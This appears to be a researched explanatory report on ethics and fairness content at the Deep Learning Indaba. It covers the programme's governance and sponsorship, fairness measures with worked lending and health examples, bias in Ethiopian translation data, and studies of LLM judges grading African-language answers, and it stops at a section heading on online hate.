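# Responsible AI, Ethics and Fairness on the Programme of the Deep Learning Indaba

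## What is the Deep Learning Indaba, and how do ethics sessions get onto its programme?

The Deep Learning Indaba is the annual gathering of Africa's machine learning students, researchers and engineers, who build computer systems that learn from data. It lasts about a week, moves from country to country, and combines the lectures and coding classes of a summer school with the talks, posters and prizes of a research conference. "Indaba" is a Zulu word for a meeting where people share news, discuss common problems and give advice. Volunteers organise the event for a charity registered in Britain. The 2026 meeting took place from 2 to 7 August at Pan-Atlantic University in Lagos, Nigeria.

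### Origins and reach

Eight organisers ran the first Indaba in Johannesburg in September 2017. Five worked at South African universities or the country's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, and three at Google or DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Strengthening African Machine Learning*, the organisers' account of that meeting, Mohamed (2017) explained why it was needed. No paper at the 2016 NIPS conference, the leading venue in the field, had an author at an African research institution, and none had in the previous ten years. The 2016 papers had more than 1,000 authors at American institutions. Mohamed acknowledged that the count covered one conference, included only accepted papers and left out Africans working abroad.

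The organisers had two aims, African participation in machine learning and diversity in the field. Ethics was part of the second aim from the start, because they linked a system's fairness to who builds it. Mohamed pointed to algorithmic bias, in which systems encode a society's prejudices and may discriminate as a result, and argued that Africans had a critical part in catching such bias while a system is still being designed.

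Almost 300 people from 22 African countries attended the Indaba in 2017. By the 2025 meeting in Kigali, attendance had grown to 988, out of 2,974 applicants, according to Deep Learning Indaba's *Impact Report 2025* (2026). The organisers gave 390 travel grants that year. Students are the main audience, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, and the organisers have been trying to bring in more academic staff.

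IndabaX events are separate, smaller events held in individual countries. A local team sends the Indaba a proposal covering content, outreach, budget and inclusion, and, if selected, receives a grant, which averaged about $2,000 in 2025. The Indaba selected teams in 47 countries that year, and 44 of the events went ahead, with about 6,000 people attending. Local teams lead these events, so the main Indaba's programme does not show what IndabaX audiences hear about ethics.

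### The 2026 theme

The organisers chose "Sovereign Intelligence: Africa's Path in a Frontier AI World" as the theme for the Lagos meeting. Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models. The Deep Learning Indaba explained sovereign intelligence on the meeting's home page as Africa's ability to build, look after and understand its own systems and data, and to set its own scientific direction. The more common term is sovereign AI, the aim that African institutions build, own and govern the data, computing power and models they depend on.

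People at the Indaba use "sovereign" to mean different things. Deep Learning Indaba's *Programme Details* (2026) describes a tutorial on renting graphics processors, the chips used to train large models, in which sovereignty meant that the machines were in Africa. In another tutorial, which taught undergraduates to build a conversational agent on small open models, it meant that no data left the student's own laptop. Neither meaning determines who governs the data or who is accountable for a system that does harm.

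This looseness bothered at least one member. Chasi (2026), who runs a start-up, asked the community to be clear about what it meant by "our data" and "sovereignty", and whether it had the infrastructure, ethics and accountability to back up those words. She made the request in *The Tensions of Pursuing African Excellence in Innovation*, a letter the Indaba published a month before the meeting. She gave the example of a developer who takes an open model with a non-commercial licence, adds a few layers, and releases the result on more permissive terms. She wrote that such a developer should not be surprised when the large company that trained the original model objects.

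### Who decides what goes on the programme

The programme has several kinds of session, and control over them is split.

| Format | What happens | Who puts it on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Keynotes and invited talks | A one-hour talk, sometimes followed by an interview on stage | Organisers invite the speaker |
| Tutorials | A taught session of two hours or more on one method or subject | Speakers propose, organisers select |
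| Skills sessions | A shorter class, up to 90 minutes, on a usable skill | Speakers propose, organisers select |
| Practicals | A coding class with a prepared notebook and tutors | Organisers, who appoint a chair for tutorials and practicals |
| Workshops and short sessions | One to three hours of talks, debate, exhibits or group work | Community members propose, reviewers select |
| Sponsor sessions | Half an hour to an hour, with the sponsor's name on it | The sponsor |

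Workshops give members the most room. For 2026 the organisers received 67 proposals for workshops and short sessions and accepted 22, or about a third, according to the announcement by the Deep Learning Indaba (2026). The year before they had accepted 12 of 42. (The announced list for 2026 prints two titles twice, and Deep Learning Indaba's *Accepted Workshops & Short Sessions* names a session on digital public infrastructure that the announcement leaves out, so the number of distinct titles is a little uncertain.)

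The Deep Learning Indaba's *Call for Workshops & Short Sessions* lists ten criteria for choosing sessions, including fit with the theme, relevance to Africa, originality, interactivity, and the team's experience and diversity. Ethics appears only once, under feasibility, where reviewers look for "risk assessment and ethical considerations, if applicable". The call has no quota or reserved slot for responsible AI, the umbrella term for work on the fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability of AI systems. A session on fairness therefore competes on the same terms as one on robotics, and the originality criterion may count against it if reviewers find the debate familiar. Recurring workshops have to show that they have changed since the last edition.

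Much of the ethics content therefore depends on what members propose. Members proposed the TrustAI workshop, which held its fourth edition in Lagos and included a session on LLM-as-judge, the use of a large language model instead of human raters to grade the output of other AI systems. They also proposed a workshop on red-teaming, which means deliberately probing an AI system to find harmful behaviour before others do, and a session on online polarisation and the use of social media as a weapon. The tutorial on responsible and sovereign AI is also in a part of the programme that organisers fill through an open call.

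The organisers set the overall theme, wrote the criteria and turned down two proposals in three, so the claim in their announcement that every workshop theme "emerges directly" from people across the continent is only partly true. They have published the titles they accepted but not the 45 they rejected, which makes it impossible to tell whether ethics proposals did better or worse than the rest. Money also limits who can propose a session, because every session takes place in person and acceptance does not include travel funding.

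Organisers can also add ethics directly, through the speakers they invite. In 2026 they invited Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, to give a keynote on whose interests AI serves.

### What the Indaba asks of researchers and funders

The Deep Learning Indaba sets out its ethical commitments in its *Code of Ethics and Conduct*. The code addresses people in the mentorship programme, but its ethics part also applies to organisations, including sponsors, that have a link with the Indaba and "carry out, fund, host" or otherwise take part in research. It opens with an African idea of familyhood and unity, giving several of its names, including *ubuntu* in Zulu and *ujamaa* in Swahili. It then lists eight principles that draw heavily on the codes of international machine learning conferences.

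Some of these are more specific than such codes tend to be:

- When the interests of groups conflict, the needs of the less advantaged should get more attention and priority.
- Harm means any negative consequence, including damage to the environment. People who cause it without intending to must undo or reduce it as far as they can.
- Researchers should talk to the communities their work is meant to serve.
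- Complying with the law on data is not enough, and ethical considerations come first.
- Researchers must consider their competing interests, including those that come from the source of their funding, and report any conflict.

The last of these bears on the sponsorship question below. The code asks for disclosure and does not ask anyone to refuse money.

The code is weaker on enforcement. It is presented as a set of guiding principles rather than prescriptive rules. The penalties it lists, from a warning to expulsion or a report to the offender's funders, fall under the code of conduct, which covers harassment and discrimination at events. For research harms, the ethics part refers readers to a closing section on "Concerns and Remediation", but the published page has no such section. A researcher could still report a risky system to the general conduct address, but the code does not explain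 what would happen next.

The Indaba also signals what it values through its prizes. The Wangari Maathai Impact Award, named after the Kenyan environmentalist who won the 2004 Nobel Peace Prize, goes to African innovators, thinkers and advocates whose work around machine learning has had a technical, social, environmental or economic impact. Ethics work is eligible but not required. Hellina Hailu Nigatu won in 2026 for her work on gender bias in machine translation across Amharic, Afan Oromo and Tigrinya. She built the tests in those languages instead of adapting English ones, and seven Ethiopian women students took part as paid researchers. The runner-up, Abdel-aziz Harane Abounounou, built the first language-processing tools for Chad's indigenous languages. Yousri Kessentini won in 2025 for software that restores and transcribes damaged historical manuscripts. In these cases, the judges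 seem to have rewarded work that serves people left out by existing technology, which includes work on bias.

### Who pays, and whether it matters

Companies, foundations and governments fund the Indaba. Its report on 2025 lists 38 major donors and funders, including Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Apple and IBM, the Gates and Mastercard foundations, the British health research charity Wellcome, Rwandan public bodies and several African companies. No single donor gave as much as 15% of the annual budget, so the Indaba does not depend on one funder. More than seven long-standing donors together gave over half of the budget. These figures do not show the technology companies' combined share, and the list counts Google and Google DeepMind separately.

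Sponsors get time on the programme in return for their support. In Lagos, Google, Microsoft, Wellcome, the African technology company Cassava and the data-science competition platform Zindi all had sessions between 6 and 7 p.m. on 3 August. The programme labels these as sponsor sessions, so readers can tell which they are. According to the published descriptions, Google's session was about how DeepMind helps developers use its newest models, Microsoft's was about foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) in science, and Cassava's was about computing power located in Africa. None of the published descriptions mentions fairness, harm or safety.

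Company staff also take part in the ordinary programme, where their presence is harder to see. Google Research's list of its people's roles at the 2026 meeting included two trustees, the sponsorship chair, the awards chair and advisers to several workshops. Four presenters on the list taught a regular tutorial on AI agents in biology. Google Research's *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2024* lists a tutorial called "Trustworthy ML" among the company's contributions, so a sponsor's employee was teaching responsible AI itself. The AI company InstaDeep pays for student travel while its staff lead tutorials, according to its *Hand in Hand for Africa's AI Future* (2025).

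The founders were the first to raise concerns about the Indaba's reliance on international organisations and technology companies. In *Africa Is Building an AI Industry That Doesn't Look Like Silicon Valley*, Gershgorn (2019) quoted them acknowledging that these groups had provided much of the money and many of the speakers for the first Indaba. They feared students would conclude that the best work happens inside those companies, and that a good career means leaving Africa. By 2019 American companies made up 11 of the 34 sponsors, and Gershgorn put the technology companies' support at roughly $300,000. The organisers responded by balancing international sponsors with local ones and giving prominence to jobs at African universities and firms. Others Gershgorn interviewed saw little alternative to foreign support. Teki Akuetteh Falconer, formerly head of Ghana's data protection commission,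 said American technology companies were among the few organisations that shared an interest in building up internet infrastructure and studying how people use it.

A sharper challenge came from inside the Indaba. In her letter *The future of AI in Africa, built by Africans, that benefits Africans* (Deep Learning Indaba, 2024), Abeba Birhane, who had just chaired the awards programme, asked whether the community was producing work that only looks beneficial while it deepens inequity and serves authoritarian regimes or big technology companies. She was challenging the research and did not mention sponsorship. The Indaba published the letter and still listed her as an adviser on awards the following year.

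No one appears to have publicly accused a sponsor of steering or blocking a session at the Indaba. The stronger form of this concern arose at ACM FAccT, the main research conference on fairness in computing. It suspended Google as a sponsor after Timnit Gebru and then Margaret Mitchell left Google's ethical AI team in the winter of 2020–21, as Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts' exit* reported. Google sponsored the Indaba in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

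The Indaba also put Mitchell on its main stage while Google was sponsoring the event. *Deep Learning Indaba 2026 Reflection* (Rabothata, 2026), an attendee's diary, confirms that the talk took place and dealt with the power of a few organisations over AI, though it gets the speaker's first name wrong. The 2025 donors included DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google. Google Research listed its people on 2026 workshops that included one about building AI agents in Africa without depending on frontier models. These facts are decent evidence against open censorship.

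It is much less informative about quieter effects, such as a topic that nobody proposes because it seems out of place. The most telling evidence of these effects is in the 2026 call for workshops, where the organisers invited applications from people working on subjects such as AI-assisted surveillance who had "previously felt that the Indaba was not a space" for that work. They did not say why anyone had felt that way.

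## What do the practicals and tutorials teach about fairness?

The Indaba announced a tutorial on fairness in 2023, a Responsible AI practical in 2024 and a tutorial on responsible and sovereign AI in 2026. Only the 2026 session has a published abstract that lists its methods and case studies. The announcements for the other two give little more than their titles.

### From a practical to a tutorial

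Saarland University announced at the time of the 2023 Indaba that Deborah Kanubala, one of its doctoral students, would run a tutorial on machine learning fairness. The announcement does not list the methods the tutorial would cover. Kanubala also sat on the Indaba's applications and selection committee and was due to moderate a panel on underrepresented groups in technology.

The practical held in Dakar a year later had a firmer place in the timetable. Deep Learning Indaba (2024) listed Responsible AI among the foundations, the topics it wanted everyone to have access to. The organisers found the application practicals, and one on reinforcement learning, through an open call that drew over 40 applications. Responsible AI was not part of that call, so it probably came from the practicals team, whose leaders worked at University College London, Google DeepMind and the French institute Inria.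 If so, the ethics teaching did not depend on a member proposing it.

Attending was still optional, because the Responsible AI class shared its two-hour slot with classes on large language models, image generation and reinforcement learning, and each participant could pick one. Those who came worked in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines explanations with code the reader can run and change. The team expected poor internet access in Senegal and made every notebook work offline on an ordinary laptop processor, so the core exercises had to be small.

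Jibril (2024) reported in *Day 2 at Deep Learning Indaba 2024* that the notebook is on GitHub in English and French. He tutored the class and had reviewed the notebooks beforehand. He wrote that participants asked informed questions about AI's effects on African societies, but he did not describe the exercises. Neither his diary nor the organisers' page names a dataset, a metric or a fix. The two sources are good evidence that the Indaba taught responsible AI through code, but they don't show which idea of fairness the students learned.

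Deep Learning Indaba's *indaba pracs 2025* (2025) describes the old one-off practical classes as "exciting, but often rushed". The organisers replaced them with "Learnathons", which began at the meeting and continued online for three more parts. At the 2026 meeting in Lagos, no session from 2 to 5 August was labelled "practical", and tutorials and skills sessions provided the hands-on teaching instead.

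Blessing Ogbuokiri's tutorial, "Responsible and Sovereign AI", was one of these. It had two hours on the afternoon of 3 August, at the same time as tutorials on graph neural networks, rented processors and AI agents for biology. Deep Learning Indaba's *Accepted Tutorials & Skill Sessions* (2026) gives its plan:

- the foundations of responsible AI, and how bias can enter at each stage of building a model
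- two standard measures of fairness, demographic parity and equalized odds
- newer work on fairness without demographic labels, and on testing models when the data they meet differ from their training data
- exercises and case studies on health risks, African languages and social media

That is a lot for two hours, and the abstract does not say how much time each part would get. (A separate tutorial covered model alignment.)

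### Two measures that can disagree

Demographic parity requires a model to give a favourable decision equally often to each group. For two groups, A and B:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Ŷ is the model's decision, where 1 means a favourable one, and G is the person's group. The vertical bar means "given that". The formula does not depend on whether a decision was correct.

Equalized odds brings in Y, the true outcome:

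P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

In lending, Y = 1 could mean that an applicant would repay. The model must approve the same share of repayers in both groups (the true-positive rate) and the same share of defaulters (the false-positive rate).

The two can conflict. For example, a hypothetical lender has 100 applicants from each group, and more of those in group A would repay.

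| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Repayers approved | 48 of 60 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Defaulters approved | 10 of 40 (25%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| All approvals | 58 of 100 (58%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |
| Approved applicants who repay | 48 of 58 (83%) | 16 of 36 (44%) |

Equalized odds holds exactly, but demographic parity fails by 22 percentage points. If r is the share of a group that would repay, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, the group's approval rate is tr + f(1 − r). When t and f are the same for both groups, the gap in approvals is (t − f) times the gap in repayment, here 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22. The approval gap disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate or if t equals f, which would mean the model approves defaulters as often as repayers.

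Closing the gap makes some people worse off, and the lender has to decide who. If it raises group B's approvals to 58, at least 38 of the loans will go to people who default, because only 20 people in B would repay. A default can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal. If the lender instead cuts group A's approvals to 36, it must turn away at least 12 repayers whom it now approves.

The choice between the measures depends largely on why only 20 people in group B would repay. Equalized odds assumes the recorded outcomes are correct. If earlier lenders charged group B higher interest, or recorded its late payments more strictly, a model can satisfy equalized odds and still pass on that treatment. Demographic parity does not rely on those records, but it also ignores real differences in who can afford a loan. In the last row of the table, fewer than half of the approved borrowers in group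 B repay, which would give the lender a reason to charge them more even though the model satisfies one of the two measures.

### When nobody recorded the groups

Both formulas need G. Ogbuokiri objects in the abstract that many responsible AI methods came from data-rich places and "rely on demographic labels or assumptions that do not transfer well" to African settings, where data may be sparse, varied or culturally nuanced.

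Without the group column, the lender in the example still knows that it approved 94 of 200 applicants, including 64 of the 80 who repaid and 30 of the 120 who defaulted. But it can no longer find out that it approved 58% of one group and 36% of the other. The model's decisions can still depend on group, because a home district or type of phone can stand in for the missing column.

A dataset can also have labels for the wrong characteristics. A Nigerian lender would learn little about differences of language, religion or region from a race column, which is common in American datasets. The objection is sound, but it applies outside Africa too, since many European datasets leave out ethnicity, partly for legal reasons.

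The abstract promises methods that work without such labels but does not name one. A well-known example is distributionally robust optimization. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss, where loss is a number measuring how wrong each prediction is. The robust version looks for the model that does best on its own worst-served people. The developer chooses a share of the data, α, and training then minimises

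the largest average loss over any set of records that makes up at least a share α of the data

Suppose that 800 of a health dataset's 1,000 patients live in cities and 200 in villages, and that nobody recorded which. One model has a loss of 0.10 for each city patient and 0.60 for each village patient, an average of 0.20. Another has losses of 0.20 and 0.30, an average of 0.22. Ordinary training selects the first because its average loss is lower. With α set at one fifth, the robust method instead compares the average loss of the worst-served 200 patients, which is 0.60 under the first model and 0.30 under the second, and selects the second. This protects the villagers without using any record of where patients live. It also guarantees that, on the training data, no group making up at least a fifth of the patients, however defined, has an average loss above 0.30.

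The method has several weaknesses:

- The worst-served fifth may not be a social group at all. It may consist of mistyped records and wrong diagnoses, and training then puts its effort into fitting errors. Sparse or poorly checked data, the setting that Ogbuokiri describes, makes this more likely.
- A group smaller than α gets no guarantee, and the developer has to choose α without knowing how large the groups are.
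- It limits errors, which is different from meeting either fairness measure. The invented lender makes 22 mistakes in group A (12 repayers refused and 10 defaulters approved) and 24 in group B. A method that evens out mistakes would have little reason to touch the 22-point gap in approvals.
- Nobody can check the result for a particular group without labels for at least a sample of people.

This last weakness limits the whole approach, because a developer can train a model without demographic labels but needs some of them to check whether it treats a given group fairly.

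### Do explanations carry over to Nigerian text?

Ogbuokiri also worked with Chioma Kamalu and Jennifer Iloekwe to test whether another standard tool, SHAP, transfers across domains. "Auditing the Portability of SHAP Explanations Across Domains" compares Nigerian text with standard benchmarks for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. The Deep Learning Indaba scheduled the paper for 5 August, in a 45-minute session with eight others.

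SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides a model's output among its inputs. It uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. For a sentence, the software hides some of the words, records the model's score, then adds one word back and records the change. A word's SHAP value is the average change from adding it, taken over every order in which the words could be added back.

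In an invented two-word review, "music mad", the word "mad" is slang for excellent. The model's probability that the text is positive is 0.50 with both words hidden, 0.60 with only "music" visible, 0.20 with only "mad" visible, and 0.25 with both visible. Adding "mad" lowers the probability by 0.30 if it comes first and by 0.35 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, −0.325. Adding "music" raises the probability by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.05 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.075. The two values sum to −0.25, which is the change from 0.50 to 0.25.

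Here the model is wrong, but the explanation is useful because it shows which word led to the error. It is worse when the explanation is wrong, giving a high value to words that hardly affect the model's decision. An audit has to distinguish errors in the model from errors in the explanation. One common check is to delete the words that SHAP ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes more than when words are deleted at random. Nigerian text could make both problems worse, since writers mix languages and models trained mainly on English often break unfamiliar words into fragments, each with its own SHAP value.

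The programme lists the paper's title and authors but no abstract or results, so we can't tell from it how well SHAP performed. The paper's inclusion does show that researchers at the Indaba saw the transfer of explanation methods as something to measure.

### Gender in Ethiopian translation data

Hellina Nigatu's research on translation, which won her the Maathai award, offers much fuller evidence. In an early part of that work, a 2024 study, she and her colleagues collected 2,400 gender-balanced sentences with translations into Amharic, Afan Oromo and Tigrinya. Human evaluators found gender bias in about 93% of the Afan Oromo sentences, 80% of the Tigrinya and 72% of the Amharic, according to the abstract on her ACL Anthology author page, *Hellina Hailu Nigatu*.

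*Evaluating Machine Translation Datasets for Low-Web Data Languages* (Nigatu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes that test as a translation of an English-centred benchmark about stereotyped occupations. The Deep Learning Indaba praised Nigatu for not adapting English benchmarks, but the praise fits her later work better than the 2024 study.

For the 2026 study, Nigatu worked with seven co-authors at two universities in Addis Ababa. They examined the data that developers use to train and test translation systems rather than the systems' output. The training data came from NLLB, which Meta gathered automatically from the web. It has 16.14 million sentence pairs for Amharic, 3.23 million for Afan Oromo and 1.39 million for Tigrinya. The team compared it with three benchmarks of about 2,000 pairs each, one of which covers only Amharic.

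They first looked at who appears in the text. Software extracted people's names, and native speakers labelled a sample of them as typically female, male or neutral. The share of female names ranged from 7.74% in the Amharic-only benchmark to 18.98% in the Afan Oromo training data.

Next they used a rule-based program called HornMorpho to count masculine and feminine verbs, since all three languages can mark the gender of a verb's subject in the verb. Masculine verbs outnumbered feminine ones in every dataset, by as much as 72 percentage points. This figure probably overstates how underrepresented women are. In Tigrinya, for instance, a group of men and women takes the masculine form, so some masculine verbs describe groups that include women. The count of names does not have this problem, and it also shows that women are underrepresented.

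The third test measured what language models learn from the data. The team further trained two small models on the NLLB text, hid words in sentences about jobs and character traits, and had the models fill the gaps. They wrote 22 sentences for each language, which produced 376 gaps. In Tigrinya, one model's answers were wrong 6.49% of the time where the context indicated a woman and 2.53% where it indicated a man. Comparing error rates between groups in this way is similar to equalized odds, although the task involves no decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan.

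More training data made the Amharic model more accurate but also more skewed towards male answers. Its wrong answers fell from 19.74% to 10.53%, while its share of male answers rose by 12 percentage points, including in sentences about women. The share rose similarly for Afan Oromo, by 17.6 points. For Tigrinya, male answers in female contexts fell by 33.85 points, so training on this collection does not always produce the skew.

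Nigatu and colleagues also found problems more basic than bias when they read about 300 of the Afan Oromo training sentences, over 40% of which were not in Afan Oromo. Amharic had the most data and more of the toxic material, including a slur for sex workers among the leading words of one topic. They concluded that quantity does not guarantee quality. Three languages are too few to show that larger datasets are worse, although Abeba Birhane and colleagues had earlier found more hateful content as image datasets grew.

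The study partly supports Ogbuokiri's objection. Counting and comparing error rates worked in all three languages, but the researchers needed native speakers and a program written for these grammars. English assumptions about stereotypes would sometimes have misled them. For example, the models consistently linked "cleaner" with men in Afan Oromo, whereas WinoBias, a widely used English test, treats it as a stereotypically female job.

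The team also worked around missing labels by making their own from names and grammar. They acknowledged that this labelling relied on stereotypes about which names are female. The method would not work for a trait such as income, which neither a name nor a verb ending reveals.

They mainly recommend checking for bias while collecting data, instead of after training a model. They noted that the three languages' communities have women's institutions, festivals and historical leaders that seldom appear in written records. Nigatu's Yeswa Stories dataset, which collects African women's narratives and experiences, aims to supply some of that missing text. The 2026 study did not evaluate translation systems, so it does not show how much better data of this kind would improve their translations.

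## Which harms and values do the talks, panels and workshops discuss?

The Indaba has used its tutorials to teach ways to measure bias in a model. Speakers in its talks, panels and workshops have also argued about harms that are harder to quantify, including poor internet access, control of AI by a few companies, tests that misjudge African languages, and online hate during a war. One workshop in 2026 was about which African values should guide the work. The Indaba published descriptions of most of these sessions beforehand, but only a few attendees have written about what the speakers said.

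### Access and data protection

The 2019 Indaba in Nairobi included a workshop on fairness, transparency and data protection. The Deep Learning Indaba lists nine speakers under "AI and Fairness", including Falconer, the former head of Ghana's data protection commission, and Vukosi Marivate, a co-founder of the Indaba. The list does not show who gave which talk.

One talk was about digital divides. In the abstract, the speaker was more cautious than the many experts who expected AI to spread through Africa as quickly as mobile phones had and to help countries skip stages of development. AI depends on data from searches, social media and connected devices, so people without affordable internet access can't use the services and are hardly represented in the data. The speaker also pointed to gaps in digital skills and warned that without local AI development Africa would keep relying on foreign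 expertise, which would weaken its sovereignty. The speaker proposed the conventional remedy of more investment in networks and competition to bring prices down.

In 2024 the Indaba's organisers still had to make every practical session work offline, which supports the concern about access. Cheaper networks would solve only part of the problem. The organisers of a 2026 workshop on digital public infrastructure, such as identity and payment systems, pointed out that services built around colonial or official languages exclude people who speak only indigenous ones.

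In another 2019 talk, the speaker asked whether national digital ID projects count men's and women's data equally. The speaker objected that official figures on phone ownership and internet use were not broken down by gender, and that governments risked building patriarchal laws and customs into the new systems.

The opening talk in 2019 treated data protection mainly as a matter of individual privacy. By 2026 the discussion had widened to include who may use large collections of data. Abdulmumin (2026), who presented at that year's workshop on African language technology, described a panel on the archives of African media organisations. One organisation in Kano, in northern Nigeria, holds more than 16 terabytes covering five years. Panellists wanted a way for researchers to use such archives ethically, and a separate panel discussed consent and what a person can claim a licence on. These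 questions are difficult because consent to a radio interview does not cover training a speech model. At another workshop, on tools for labelling data, participants suggested "data visitation", in which the data stay where they are and people label them online.

### Who controls AI?

Margaret Mitchell criticised the AI industry in her keynote on 4 August 2026, "Who defines AI, and whose interests does it serve?". The Deep Learning Indaba announced that she would show how a small set of actors largely controls how AI advances, and how this risks putting power and market position ahead of "measurable human benefit". Rabothata reported hearing much the same argument. Raesetje Sefala, a researcher at the DAIR Institute, then led a conversation with Mitchell on stage. Rabothata wrote that they discussed responsible and inclusive AI further, but gave no details.

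Few people would dispute that a handful of companies build the most capable models, but it is harder to show that this harms the people who use them. The strongest reply to Mitchell is that people can gain a great deal from technology they do not control. A clinic or a small software firm can use a frontier model for a tiny fraction of the cost of training one. Jain (2026), in *The State of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Africa*, cited a forecast by the African Development Bank that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's GDP and create 40 million jobs by 2035. The bank's lower estimate is $250 billion. If even that is roughly right, African economies would forgo a lot of income by waiting until African institutions own their models.

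The forecast gives weaker support than it appears to, because it covers AI of every kind, including small models that African developers could run themselves, and so does not isolate the value of access to frontier models. It also gives totals, which do not show who would receive the money. Mitchell's standard was measurable benefit, and the evidence for that is patchy. The organisers of a 2026 workshop on evaluating AI in health care said there was little evidence that clinical decision tools are safe and effective, especially in low- and middle-income countries.

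Both sides could be right, since a user may benefit from a model and still have no say when its owner raises the price or drops support for a language. Kate Kallot, founder of the African AI company Amini, took a middle position in the description of her invited talk. She wrote that access to frontier models would not be enough without computing power, connectivity, energy and trusted data, and asked whether African communities must keep adapting to technology built elsewhere. Amini builds AI infrastructure, so it stands to gain if others agree with her. The workshop "Whose Intelligence?" discussed the same dependence for AI agents.

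### Can a language model grade African-language answers?

At the first TrustAI workshop, in 2023, researchers presented papers on fairness in credit scoring, gender bias in the numerical representations of words, and attacks on software that detects offensive Arabic. Abeba Birhane gave a keynote called "Larger isn't always better", and the panel included staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The organisers devoted the fourth edition, on 7 August 2026, to a single subject, LLM-as-judge. They argued that developers train most leading models mainly on Western data, so using them as judges may build Western biases into evaluation. African researchers often have little money for human raters, so they are more likely to use automated judges. The organisers added that automated grading takes work away from African data workers.

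The error they feared could arise and spread as follows:

1. A developer gives the judge a question, another model's answer and grading instructions, and the judge returns a score.
2. The judge has learned from little text in the language. Yoruba, for example, makes up 0.008% of Common Crawl, a web archive widely used for training, according to the citation for one of the Indaba's 2026 awards.
3. Without enough knowledge of the language or local custom, the judge's score depends more on other features, such as fluency or similarity to Western sources. A fluent wrong answer can then beat a correct local one.
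4. The developer trains a model on these scores, which makes the kind of answer that the judge prefers more likely.
5. If the same judge tests the new model, the score rises, and the developer sees an improvement.

Some errors do more damage than others. Write the judge's score as

j = h + b

where h is the score a competent speaker would give and b is the judge's error. If b is the same for every answer, the average score is wrong but the ranking is right, and training on that ranking does no harm. The trouble comes when b varies. Suppose a speaker gives a plain, correct answer 2 points and a fluent, wrong one 0, while the judge gives them 1 and 2. Here b is −1 for the correct answer and +2 for the wrong one, and training favours the wrong one.

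*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a position paper, argues that researchers adopted LLM judges before properly testing them. It examines uses including data labelling and safety alignment, where a judge's mistakes can pass into other models.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture* (2026) compares the scores that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human annotator gave to 1,238 responses. The responses came from seven models answering 59 questions, each asked in three ways. Both graders used four criteria, shown here by their codes.

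| Criterion | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Identical scores | Human average | Judge average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF | 0.11 | 0.28 | 59.8% | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| RR | 0.10 | 0.24 | 59.9% | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| LQ | 0.83 | 0.89 | 90.9% | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| PP | 0.26 | 0.88 | 22.1% | 0.77 | 1.56 |

Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On EF, the judge and the human gave identical scores about 60% of the time, yet kappa is only 0.11. The human gave nearly every response a zero, so any judge that also gave many zeros would often match by chance. The judge's average score was more than ten times the human's.

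On PP, the judge scored responses about twice as high as the human did but ranked them in nearly the same order, so the inflated scores are close to harmless. On EF and RR, the judge also ranked responses poorly, so a developer who trained on those scores would largely be teaching the model the judge's errors. The study used one human annotator and a judge model from early 2025, and a newer judge might do better.

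A judge can also be consistent and wrong. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) evaluated AI-generated stories for five African communities, using a judge to mark passages and put each in a category. Across three runs, the judge's categories agreed 87.5% of the time on average. But when its marks were compared with human ones under the strictest matching rule, its F1 score was only 0.08 for Hausa and 0.07 for isiXhosa. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses passages or marks the wrong ones. The human annotators also agreed with each other much less than the judge's runs did, so some of the mismatch probably comes from the difficulty of the task.

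The Igbo judge's scores were too high, but in *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a study of language tutoring, GPT-5.2 mostly gave lower scores than native speakers of ten African languages did, so no single correction would work for both studies. The gap between GPT-5.2 and the native speakers was larger for Yoruba and Zulu, and smaller on coherence and naturalness than on linguistic accuracy.

Model judges do much better on simple tasks. *To Lie or Not to Lie* (2026) had three models decide whether a response complied with a request for misinformation or refused it. They typically matched human annotators more than 85% of the time, although agreement was notably lower for Igbo. Results were strong for Arabic, Turkish, English and French, which suggests that the amount of text available in a language matters more for this task than whether the text is Western. Cultural bias could still matter more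 when a judge has to assess a custom or a story. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a similar gap between tasks. In one study it covers, GPT-4o's agreement with humans (kappa) was 0.42 for spotting assumptions about gender but 0.03 for overall quality.

The evidence therefore supports the TrustAI organisers' concern about reliability better than it supports their explanation. A researcher with a small budget could pay native speakers to grade a random sample and use the difference between their grades and the judge's to correct the judge's average, but this would not fix a bad ranking.

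Marivate discussed measurement more broadly in his keynote on 5 August, "What Do Our Benchmarks Actually Measure?". According to the published description, many benchmarks assume standardised text, stable spelling and plenty of labelled data, and favour whatever is easiest to measure. In Yoruba, for example, *ọkọ̀* means vehicle and *ọkọ* means husband, but many people type without diacritics. A test that requires an exact match can therefore fail a correct answer, while one that ignores diacritics can pass a wrong one. In *The Deep Learning Indaba is, and always will be, its people* (2026), a post on his website, Marivate wrote that the talk fitted closely with his year's research on better evaluations for African languages.

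Others at the 2026 meeting offered alternatives. Akinbobola Adegboyega won the master's thesis award for testing whether translations preserve the emotion of a Yoruba text, using more than 200 pairs of paragraphs that native speakers had checked. YUX Cultural AI Lab and Microsoft Research Africa ran a workshop on studies in Rwanda, Kenya and Senegal, whose methods included asking people to keep diaries of their AI use. These methods can reveal failures that a fixed list of questions misses, but they take longer and need more people.

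### Online hate and the war in northern Ethiopia

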